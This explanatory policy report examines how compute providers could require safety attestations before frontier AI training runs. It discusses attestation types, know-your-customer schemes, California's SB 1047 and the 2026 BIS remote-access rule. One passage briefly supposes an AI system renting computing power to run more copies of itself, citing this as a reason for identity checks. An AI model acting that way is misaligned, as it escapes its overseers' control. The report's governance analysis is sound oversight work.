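# Safety and security attestations that compute providers could require before large AI training runs

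## Why compute providers are asked to check AI developers

Compute providers are companies that supply large amounts of computing power for AI work, either to paying customers or to their own AI teams. Developers, the organisations that train AI models, depend on them. Frontier developers depend on them most, because training models at or near the most capable level takes many thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers and lawmakers have therefore proposed that providers ask developers for evidence about safety and security before serving a very large training job. This evidence could be proof of registration with a regulator, a published safety framework, evaluation results or a security certificate.

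Whether requiring attestations would help depends on what evidence a provider could ask for, who could check it, and what a developer would do differently in response. Checking that a document is accurate is much harder than asking for it, and a provider may lack both the access and the expertise to do so.

### What goes into a training run

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation, the basic unit of computation, as a single calculation on computer hardware, typically one multiplication or addition. Training consists almost entirely of such calculations. A model has a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output falls short, and slightly adjusts the weights. Accelerators are chips that do this arithmetic in parallel and very fast. The best known are graphics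 processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American company Nvidia. A computer with one or more accelerators is a node, linked nodes form a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and network connections.

Developers want so many operations because more of them make better models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes research showing that a model's performance on its training task rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. The paper estimates that the computing power used for notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010.

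The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Reaching that total in 100 days takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. If each accelerator sustains 10^15 operations per second (a round number for illustration), that requires some 11,600 accelerators running continuously. A run of this size needs a large data centre with the chips close together and a lot of electricity, so it would be hard to carry out unnoticed.

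A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data, and developers of language models divide it into stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the model trains further on examples that people have picked or written, and undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted based on a score for each attempt. Some abilities may appear only in post-training, so tests at the end of pre-training can miss them.

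During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Engineers can use a checkpoint to resume after a hardware failure, give it to testers, or move it to a different data centre and continue training there. A training run is therefore not always one unbroken job in one building, which makes it harder to attach conditions to it. Running the finished model to answer users' requests, known as inference, also takes a great deal of computing power, often from the same providers.

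### Where the computing power comes from

Developers get their computing power in three main ways, and the differences bear on how much a provider's check could be worth.

Many AI developers rent computing power from a public cloud company. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that "public" means the service is open to many customers on demand, not that a government runs it. They name Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the market leaders, with Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also supplying AI computing at scale from China. People in the industry call the largest of these companies hyperscalers. Customers send their code and data to the provider's machines and never take possession of the chips.

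The best-known developers tend to have closer ties to their compute providers. In 2024 OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. A provider may go further and build a dedicated site, a cluster that it owns and one developer uses. Lehdonvirta and colleagues class this as a private cluster, a type that the owner can use for its own AI work or rent to another company.

Other developers own their data centres. Meta trained its early language models, Llama and Llama 2, on private clusters and has kept building data centres since. Its site in El Paso, Texas, was still under construction in August 2026, as an aerial photograph in Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability* shows. Google both sells cloud computing to outsiders and trains its own models.

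Asking compute providers to check their customers makes most sense in ordinary rentals, where provider and developer are separate companies with separate interests. A provider that has built a site for one developer, or holds a stake in it, has a lot to lose by turning that developer away. When a company trains on its own machines, no outside supplier can check it. The proposal by Heim and colleagues covers companies that supply only themselves, so that a technology firm could not escape the rules by classing its usage as internal. But such a company would still be checking itself, so the check would need someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an independent certifier, to be worth much.

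### Why a supplier would check its customer

Governments often get private companies to apply rules to other people. Lawyers and political scientists call these companies regulatory intermediaries. Airlines are the most familiar example. Aviation rules require them to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain circumstances. Although airlines don't make passengers dangerous and can't judge their character, they get this job because every passenger has to go through them, and because refusing someone at the gate works better than pursuing them after the flight. Banks do something similar when they identify their customers and watch for money laundering.

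Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers are in a similar position to the banks that governments rely on for financial checks. Regulators learn about frontier AI mostly from what developers choose to report, and developers have growing reasons to slant the results. A handful of providers serve many developers, so a government can reach those developers through far fewer firms than it needs for financial checks. Providers can also use the size of an order to identify which customers to check, without affecting the rest.

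Computing is also easier to oversee because it is physical. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out that a government can detect large clusters, measure their use, and keep particular people away from them, none of which works well with data or algorithms because those are easy to copy. Supply is concentrated too. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six hyperscalers' cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area). Of the 187 regions, 101 offered GPUs, and 49 of those 101 were in the United States or China. Nvidia's H100, then the strongest GPU for training, was available in nine regions, eight of them American and one Dutch. The census is old for this industry, counted regions rather than chips, and left out Google's own accelerators, but it suggests why rules in a few countries could reach a large share of the market.

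The airline comparison is imperfect because governments issue passports, but no authority issues an equivalent document for safe AI models. An airline clerk only has to check that the passport is genuine and that the face matches, whereas much of what a developer could show a compute provider would be written by the developer itself.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield favour applying rules to computing power, but they also list several reasons to doubt the approach. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of reaching any given ability, so a threshold that catches dangerous models today may miss them later. Specialised models may need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the executive order's threshold. Giving more people access to customers' information increases the chance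 of a leak. Control over computing power is also political power, which officials and companies could abuse. They propose limiting such controls to very large jobs, and reserving advance checks for harms too great to compensate for afterwards. This would restrict the controls to frontier training, where the case for them is strongest, and leave out small specialised models.

### The four roles of a provider

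Heim and colleagues describe four roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Each has a counterpart in what airlines already do.

As a securer, the provider protects the building, the hardware and the network, using measures such as locks, cameras and guards to keep thieves from stealing the weights of a half-trained model. In 2024 the paper rated this ordinary protection as probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers also invested in their own security, but not against well-resourced and persistent experts.

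Record keeping requires little extra work from providers. Cloud companies already log which customer used which machines and for how long, so that they can bill for it. If a model later caused serious harm, investigators could use those logs to find out who had trained it and when. Under the proposal, the provider would keep most of this information private and hand it over only where the law required.

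A verifier compares what the developer has declared with what the provider can observe. Suppose a developer states that it is training several models, each too small to trigger a reporting duty. The provider can look at how much computing power the developer's jobs use and judge whether the statement is plausible. Without seeing the developer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what the developer trained the models on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

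As an enforcer, the provider withholds or limits its service. It might close the account of a customer who has broken the rules, or take a milder step, such as reducing the customer's capacity during an investigation. Providers control the hardware and the accounts, and they already revoke access routinely. They could also act on a tip from the police, without having found the violation themselves.

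A compute provider that requires evidence before a training run combines verification with enforcement. Under one proposal, the provider requires proof that the developer has notified the government of a run above the reporting threshold, and withholds access to the cluster until the proof arrives. The advantage is that the provider does not have to inspect the job. It only has to recognise a valid receipt, which the government office that issued it can confirm. Evidence about safety itself is harder to check, because the provider would have to judge its content or find somebody who could.

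### What US law requires now

The closest US rule in force concerns the customer's identity rather than the safety of its models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

The new rule targets a workaround to export controls. Those controls barred Chinese companies from buying the strongest AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips by the hour from data centres in nearby countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice.

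A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. To show that it had no such knowledge, the supplier should keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre does not provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set a similar condition for certain chip sales to China, requiring the recipient to screen remote users to keep out unauthorised parties.

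US law therefore already accepts that a supplier in this industry must find out about customers further down the supply chain, and that customers' refusal to answer counts against them. But the required checks concern ownership. These rules do not require anyone to ask whether a customer has a safety framework, has tested its models or protects them from theft, and no other US federal rule now in force appears to require compute providers to ask. Ownership is also easier to check, since a supplier can look it up in company filings and share registers.

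Some lawmakers want to go much further. Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. A provider could also act without waiting for Congress by writing safety conditions into its terms of service, as Heim and colleagues suggest, and enforcing them like any other term. But a developer that dislikes the conditions can move to a provider that has none. Even a binding national law would face a version of this problem, so Heim and colleagues think several countries would need to adopt an oversight scheme, or the work would move to wherever the rules were loosest.

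## What an attestation is, and how it differs from verification

A provider that writes safety conditions into its terms has to say what evidence it will accept. Most proposals call that evidence an attestation. In its broadest sense, an attestation is a formal statement that something is true, made to someone who will rely on it.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define attestation more strictly, as issuing a statement "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European cloud project, reproduces this wording. Before the statement is issued, somebody must set the requirements, gather evidence and decide that the evidence is good enough. A chief executive who signs a letter saying "our models are safe" has made an attestation only in the broad sense, because the letter names no requirement and nobody has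 demonstrated that one was met. According to the glossary entry, the statement also gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines verification as using objective evidence to confirm that something is true. The party making the statement should not control that evidence, because the check would then still depend on that party's word. Attestation and verification can each occur without the other, as when a provider holds a signed statement that nobody has verified.

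Who does the checking also matters. ISO/IEC distinguish a first party, which supplies the thing being checked; a second party, which has an interest in using it; and a third party, which is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using it. A consultant the developer hires and controls still counts as a first party, and so do investors. A cloud company with a stake in a developer would therefore arguably be a first party when checking that developer.

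### Five things that people call attestations

A self-attestation is a statement that a developer signs about itself and that no outside party checks before the provider accepts it. Merkel (2021), in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, describes the supplier's own declaration as by far the most common way of showing that products on the world market meet their requirements. The international standard for these declarations requires the issuer to identify itself, the product, the requirements and the person signing. The issuer must also have procedures for keeping the product compliant, and must reassess the declaration when something changes.

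PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard from the body that oversees American auditors, covers attestation reports, in which an accountant reports on a subject, or on a claim about it, for which somebody else is responsible. SOC 2, a report on a service company's controls over matters such as security, is an attestation report, although people often call it a certificate. The depth of the work varies. GAO's *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements*, part of the US government's audit rules, lists three services: an examination; a review, which gives only limited assurance; and agreed-upon procedures, which end without any opinion or conclusion. A developer could truthfully tell its provider that it had an accountant's attestation report after any of them.

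A certificate is an attestation by a third party, usually that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a company's management system, meaning its way of finding and handling security risks, so a certified company can still suffer a theft. Accreditation is an attestation by a separate body that a certifier is competent to do the work.

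An entry in a public register is usually the weakest evidence. It shows that a developer notified a regulator, and perhaps that the developer filled in every field. The regulator confirms that it received the form, but the information in it comes from the developer. The entry is not government approval unless the law requires the regulator to review the contents, though readers can easily mistake it for approval.

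Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, relies on signed measurements from a machine instead of a person's statement. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme for the body that develops internet standards. A component that is hard to alter, such as permanently stored code, measures the next program before it starts, typically by computing a short digital fingerprint of it. That program then measures the one after it, and so on. The machine signs the measurements with a secret key, and a verifier compares them with the values it expects. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer that vouches for the hardware then knows which programs started, but not whether they are good ones. For example, a developer could prove that a machine had loaded a particular training program without showing whether the resulting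 model was dangerous.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes that evidence can take, and both also apply to paper documents. In the passport model, the party under examination takes its evidence to a verifier, gets a result, and shows it to whoever asks. A registration receipt works this way. In the background-check model, the party gives its evidence to whoever will rely on the result, and they pass the evidence to a verifier for an opinion. A provider that forwards a developer's test results to an outside expert would be doing this. The drawback is that the provider handles the evidence, which a developer will dislike if the provider also builds competing models.

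### Four questions for any attestation

Merkel breaks the assessment of a product into four questions: how should it perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? With some changes they become a test for anything a developer might hand to a provider:

1. What is the claim, and as of what date?
2. Who makes it?
3. Who has checked it, and how?
4. What happens if it is false?

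The last question is needed because a formal statement does not carry a penalty by itself. The table applies the questions to each form of attestation.

| Form | The claim | Who makes it | Who has checked it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Whatever the provider asked for, or the developer chose to state | The developer, through a named signatory | Possibly nobody outside the developer | Depends on the contract and the law |
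| Accountant's report | A company's controls, or its account of them, meet set criteria | The accountant, often on top of the company's own claim | The accountant, to the depth agreed | The accountant risks its reputation, its licence and a lawsuit |
| Certificate | Something within a stated scope meets a standard | The certifier | The certifier | The certifier can withdraw it |
| Register entry | The developer notified the regulator | The regulator for receipt, the developer for the contents | Often nobody, as to the contents | Depends on the penalties in the law |
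| Remote attestation | Certain programs started on a certain machine | A chip, with its manufacturer vouching for it | A verifier that compares measurements | The relying party can refuse access if it finds out |

The third question rarely has a yes-or-no answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of frontier developers. At the lowest level, an auditor typically spends a few weeks testing one system and takes what the company says "largely at face value". That can expose a glaring gap between a policy and the paperwork, but not an undisclosed training run or deliberate concealment. At the second, the auditor spends months, interviews staff, reruns some of the company's tests and relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that nobody is deliberately deceiving it. Only the top two levels aim to catch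 deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible. A provider that knows only that a developer was "independently audited" therefore doesn't know whether the auditor checked for deception.

### Which claims are easier to check

The attestation "We have published a safety framework" is a claim about a document that sets out which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anyone can check the claim by finding the page, reading the date and comparing the contents with a list. The developer is not claiming that the framework is good, which would take an expert to judge.

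"We follow our framework" is a claim about conduct. Evidence exists because the events have already happened, but the developer holds nearly all of it, in test logs, approval records and staff memories. Outsiders see it only with the developer's consent, and usually see only a sample. In an example finding that Brundage and colleagues give for their second level, the auditor confirms that the company followed its release procedure "for this deployment", whereas the developer's claim covers every deployment. Even a diligent auditor would struggle to show that the company had left out nothing relevant, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

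"We will stop if the model reaches this threshold" is a claim about the future, so no one can yet check whether it is true. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about events that have occurred and results that already exist, and "validation" for claims about future use. Validation confirms only that a claim is plausible. A checker can ask whether the developer has defined the threshold, who has the power to stop, and whether stopping would break promises to customers. But a developer can make the promise sincerely and still drop it a year later, after a change of management or a rival's breakthrough.

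"The model cannot help someone build a biological weapon" is a universal negative claim about the model. One success would refute it, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. The testers may not have found the right prompts, the model may perform below its ability under test, or the developer may later connect it to tools that make it more capable. Testing can support only a much narrower claim. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a short audit in which testers with three weeks of access find no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

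Those last two are in that order because events can settle a promise. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer either stops or carries on. A claim that a model is unable to do something can be disproved but never proved, and before a training run the model does not exist. One could argue for the reverse order, since a tester can start work on a finished model today and nobody can test a promise.

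A provider can often get a claim that is easier to check by asking the developer to word it differently. Someone with access to the logs and the checkpoint could confirm "We ran these tests on this checkpoint in March, and these were the scores", because it describes past conduct. This is a much weaker claim than "the model is safe", but it is specific enough for the provider to hold the developer to it.

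### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer truthfully tells its compute provider that it has published a safety framework. The four-page document says the developer will take "appropriate measures" if a model becomes dangerous, but does not name any capability, test or person in charge. The chief executive signs the statement, and the provider checks it in a minute by opening the web page. The statement is true and would stay true however the developer behaved afterwards, so no penalty applies. The problem is that the provider asked only whether a framework existed.

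Now suppose that a different developer states that its safety team was free to block the release of its previous model. In fact, the chief executive had privately told the team that the release would go ahead whatever the tests showed. The minutes record the team's approval, and an auditor who compares them with the release log finds everything in order. No outsider will find out unless someone who heard the conversation talks. Even if the contract provides for damages of $50 million, a one-in-a-hundred chance of exposure makes the expected cost of the lie $500,000, which a developer might well accept to avoid a week's delay.

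In the last case the developer holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for the online service through which customers use its finished models. The certifier was honest and thorough. But the provider wants to know whether thieves could copy a model's weights during training, when the weights are kept on other systems, with different staff and looser controls, which the certifier never examined. Brundage and colleagues call this a boundary mismatch, and note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. Nobody has made a false statement, so nobody is in breach. To find the mismatch, the provider would have to read the scope of the certificate and compare it with the systems it cares about, which is tedious but needs no special access.

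### What a provider gains from a statement it cannot check

A signed statement records what the developer claimed, when, and who signed it. If a model later causes serious harm, investigators can compare that record with the developer's internal documents, which a court may be able to demand even though the provider could not. Some statements that nobody can check in advance can therefore be checked afterwards. Merkel points out that once an attestation is public, other interested parties can verify or challenge it. For an AI developer, those parties include its own employees, who may know that it is false. A provider that keeps the statement private loses this outside scrutiny.

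The provider can also make the statement a term of the contract. An attestation carries no legal guarantee by itself, so the contract has to supply one, such as a right to suspend service if the statement proves false or if the developer fails to correct it when the facts change. Without such a clause, a provider could face a claim for breach of contract if it cut off a large customer during a training run because it suspected poor safety practice. The clause means the provider has to show only that the statement was untrue, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. It still works only if someone discovers the problem and the provider is willing to lose the revenue.

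A named signatory makes it easier to hold someone liable. A provider that loses money because it relied on a false statement may be able to recover the loss, and the signatory will find it hard to deny that the company made the statement. The consequences also depend on who receives it. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, whereas a private company that receives one generally has to sue. Promises about the future are harder to enforce, because unless the contract makes them binding, the provider would usually have to prove that the developer never meant to keep them. Other industries offer some evidence on whether the risk of liability makes developers behave better.

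Requiring an attestation also protects the provider, which can show after an accident that it asked the question and received an answer. This has a drawback for everyone else, because a provider that feels protected by the attestation has less reason to investigate when something looks wrong.

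## Proposals to make proof a condition of compute

Proposals to have compute providers set conditions for their customers date from 2023. Under most of them, the provider would check who is renting the machines and tell the government about certain customers, while the developer and its regulator would remain responsible for the safety of the training. A few go further and make access depend on a licence or on proof that the developer has notified the government.

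### Licences and customer checks

In May 2023 Microsoft published a blueprint for governing AI. It proposed that governments require licences for developers of the most capable models and for the data centres that ran them, and that licensed models run only in licensed data centres. An operator would have to meet standards for physical and digital security to get a licence, and would have to know its customers as banks do. A government agency would examine the evidence. Microsoft could be comfortable with this, since it already ran large, well-guarded data centres and smaller rivals would have found the standards harder to meet.

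*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) develops the banking comparison in detail. Its scheme applies to customers whose total operations pass a threshold, and a provider can calculate that total from the chip-hours it bills. The provider would gather information about these customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report to the government anyone who fits a profile that officials consider high-risk. The government could then require the provider to deny them access. Providers would have to cooperate, because a customer could stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several of them.

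Customers in this scheme prove only their identity, so one with genuine papers and a reckless training plan would pass. Egan and Heim suggest that future rules for frontier models could use the same kind of threshold, with the provider as "a natural checkpoint". They also suggest a use for identity checks that banks never needed, stopping an AI system from renting machines, for instance to run more copies of itself.

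Egan and Heim mention a blunter proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection. He wanted the United States to limit the use of its best chips to organisations that agreed to minimum standards. Nobody could check at the time of sale whether a buyer would keep that promise.

### Executive Order 14110 and later proposals

According to Heim and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, called on compute providers to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department followed with a detailed proposed rule for cloud providers in January 2024. Providers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, certify to the department every year that they had a procedure for doing so, and report large training runs by foreign customers that could aid malicious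 cyber activity. Customers would have supplied names and payment details, but nothing about safety. The department had not issued a final rule by the time the order ended.

Those identity checks did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers who use computing power at frontier scale, and that they take on verification and enforcement. As part of this, a provider would withhold its cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government. They list similar powers, such as restricting a customer that lacks a required developer's licence or declining to host an unlicensed model. In each case the provider would apply a public authority's decision, which only works if some authority issues the receipts or licences. The order's reporting duty ended with the order, but registration laws now in force could supply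 similar receipts.

In a 2025 paper on institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield has the state, rather than the compute provider, decide whether a developer may train a model. As next steps for national rules based on compute thresholds, he suggests risk assessments and approvals before training, usage reports from data centres, and a further gate before release. A developer that failed its assessment would not be allowed to train, and the data centres' reports would help the regulator notice if it trained anyway. Other recent American proposals set conditions later in a model's life. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the largest models to put them through a federal evaluation programme before deployment, but would set no conditions on the training run itself.

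### What California's SB 1047 required

California came closest to placing duties on both the developer and the provider. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average cloud prices, and some models made by further training existing ones.

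Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to do several things:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, with sophisticated attackers in mind;
- build the ability to shut down promptly the training, the model and any copies under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol, and put senior staff in charge of following it;
- publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets, and send that copy to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full text.

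The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. It also had to set out when the developer would shut the model down and how the developer could change the protocol. The bill required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had complied. At least on paper, this would rule out an empty framework like the four-page one described earlier, because a promise of "appropriate measures" would not meet that standard. But nobody had to approve the protocol before training began.

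The remaining duties applied later. Before putting the model to use, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. From January 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

The bill imposed duties on compute providers, which it called operators of computing clusters, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to log the customer's internet addresses and times of access, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's jobs promptly.

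The bill did not connect these two sets of duties. An operator that concluded that a customer intended to train a covered model did not have to refuse the customer, alert anyone or ask for the protocol. A law-abiding developer would already have published its protocol by then, so one more line in the bill could have required the operator to confirm that a protocol existed before starting the job. Even this minimal check would have caught a developer that had ignored the law altogether.

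The definition of a cluster left another gap, because it covered only those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 accelerators at roughly 10^15 each. A cluster that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A cluster of 40,000 accelerators would need about a month, yet its operator would have had no duties. Chips run faster at lower numerical precision, and the bill did not say which precision to use, so the real cut-off might have been nearer 50,000. A developer training on its own cluster was also not accountable to any separate operator.

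#### How the bill changed

The March 2024 version of the bill set stricter requirements before training, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

| | March 2024 version | Version passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question before training | Can the developer reasonably exclude that the model will have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability? | Has the developer put its protections and protocol in place? |
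| First formal statement | Before training, under penalty of perjury | Within 30 days after first putting the model to use, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
| Who received it | A new state office, the Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General |
| When the operator rechecked a customer | Every year | Before each further use, if the customer used that much computing power repeatedly |

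In the March version of the bill, a developer that could not exclude hazardous capabilities could still train, provided it adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. The trouble was that a developer that did exclude them had to swear that a model that did not yet exist would have none. Legislators softened the penalty for mistakes by treating a developer that made an error in good faith as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had corrected the error. By July, the text before the California Legislature instead required developers to make preparations before training and to sign a yearly certificate, still under penalty of perjury. The bill that passed dropped the perjury clause.

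The passed bill also dropped the March version's requirement that operators validate each customer's details annually. The final text instead required a check before each use. A customer that rented a cluster for three separate runs in one year would have been checked before each run, while one that rented it once for eighteen months would have been checked only at the start. The bill did not define a single use, so a developer with a standing reservation could have argued that it never began a new one. The recheck covered only identity, purpose and intent to train, and left it to the auditor to check whether the developer still followed its protocol.

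#### Penalties and the veto

The Attorney General could seek a court order against any violation, but developers faced larger fines than operators. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could be fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For the smallest run that the bill covered, which cost $100 million, the first fine could reach $10 million. An operator that skipped its checks could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

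Newsom objected to the bill's scope. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. This is a serious objection to compute thresholds in general, including any condition that a provider applies based on order size. It is a weaker objection to checking large runs at all, because those checks can be worthwhile even if small models also need attention.

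### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 is the nearest thing in American law to a condition on renting computing power. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, it requires a licence once a data centre provides companies from China and other listed countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

That unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so 12 million is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, also gives a figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Running continuously at full speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years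 to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

A chip supplier needs the licence only if it knows of the forbidden use, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability of that use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming this knowledge when a data centre will not answer questions about its customers' owners.

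Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving listed-country companies above the threshold after the sale. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or face future export restrictions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

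The rule's main test is ownership. Holland & Knight points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a listed-country company or supplies models to one, so applying it means asking on whose behalf the customer is working. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, is exempt, but claiming the exemption requires a report to BIS about the use. No part of the test concerns safety, so a Chinese-owned company with excellent safety practices would count towards the threshold, while an American-owned company with none would not unless it was working for a listed-country company.

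BIS may also have stretched its powers. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access. If it did need that authority, a safety condition imposed through export controls would probably be even harder to defend in court, because it would regulate a domestic developer's conduct and involve no foreign buyer.

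### The argument for a safety condition

None of these measures has yet made an American provider ask for evidence of safety before a run. The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. A developer needs one of a small number of suppliers to carry out a very large training run.
2. Those suppliers are able to refuse.
3. Useful evidence about safety exists before training begins.
4. Somebody competent can check that evidence.
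5. A refusal, or the prospect of one, changes what the developer does.

If any of these claims is false, the requirement produces only paperwork. The market is concentrated enough to make the claim about suppliers plausible, except for companies that own their clusters. Evidence available before training has to concern the developer's preparations, and California's legislators accepted this when they replaced a determination about the future model with a protocol. A competent outsider with access could check some of those preparations. The weakest claims are that suppliers can refuse and that refusal changes developers' conduct, and competition between providers threatens both.

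### Why a provider might not refuse

Providers can technically refuse a training run. Egan and Heim stress that a provider can cut off remote access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip it has exported. But a provider may not want to refuse, because turning away a $100 million run loses all of that revenue, while the benefit of safer training is spread over everyone, including the rival that takes the customer. SB 1047's fine of $50,000 would have done little to change this incentive, and it applied only to failures to identify customers and keep records.

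Providers can't easily fix this by agreeing to refuse certain customers, because such an agreement among competitors can break antitrust law, even with good motives. Egan and Heim saw a milder form of this problem in sharing information about risky customers, and asked the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

Providers might also refuse customers too readily. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models themselves, so each could use a vague safety condition to delay a competitor. The March version of SB 1047 prohibited operators from unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive activity in deciding prices and access, but the passed bill left out this prohibition. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, since their scheme applies only to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and customers running workloads worth tens of millions of dollars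 or more. Fewer companies would be affected, but an unfair refusal would also do the most damage in a small field of direct rivals.

The best answer to both worries is to leave the provider little discretion. If a law required every provider to withhold access until it had a valid receipt from a regulator, no provider would lose customers by being stricter than the rest, and none could invent grounds for refusal. The fine for serving a customer without a receipt would have to be large compared with the revenue from the run. The drawback is that providers could require nothing beyond the receipt, so the quality of the check would depend on the regulator.

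### Why a refusal might change little

When a compute provider demands evidence, a developer can change its conduct, move to a provider that does not require evidence, or submit the paperwork without changing its conduct. If the developer cares only about cost, it will change its conduct only when that is the cheapest option.

In a hypothetical case, better testing and security would cost the developer $20 million, and moving to another provider would cost $50 million in delay and engineering. A false statement has a 1% chance of being exposed, which would cost the developer $100 million, so the expected cost of lying is $1 million. The developer therefore signs and changes nothing. Improving its testing and security would become the cheapest option only if the chance of exposure rose above 20%. If moving cost only $10 million, no amount of checking would lead the developer to make those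 improvements, because moving would be cheaper.

A safety condition therefore needs both a rule that binds all the likely providers, so that moving is expensive, and checks good enough to make an empty or false statement risky. In the example, neither is enough alone. SB 1047's audits and its protections for employees who reported violations to the Attorney General would have made exposure more likely. Moving is cheap while a developer is still choosing a provider and expensive once its data and software are in place, so a condition in the first contract is easier to avoid than one added later, though adding one later invites disputes over whether the provider was entitled to do so.

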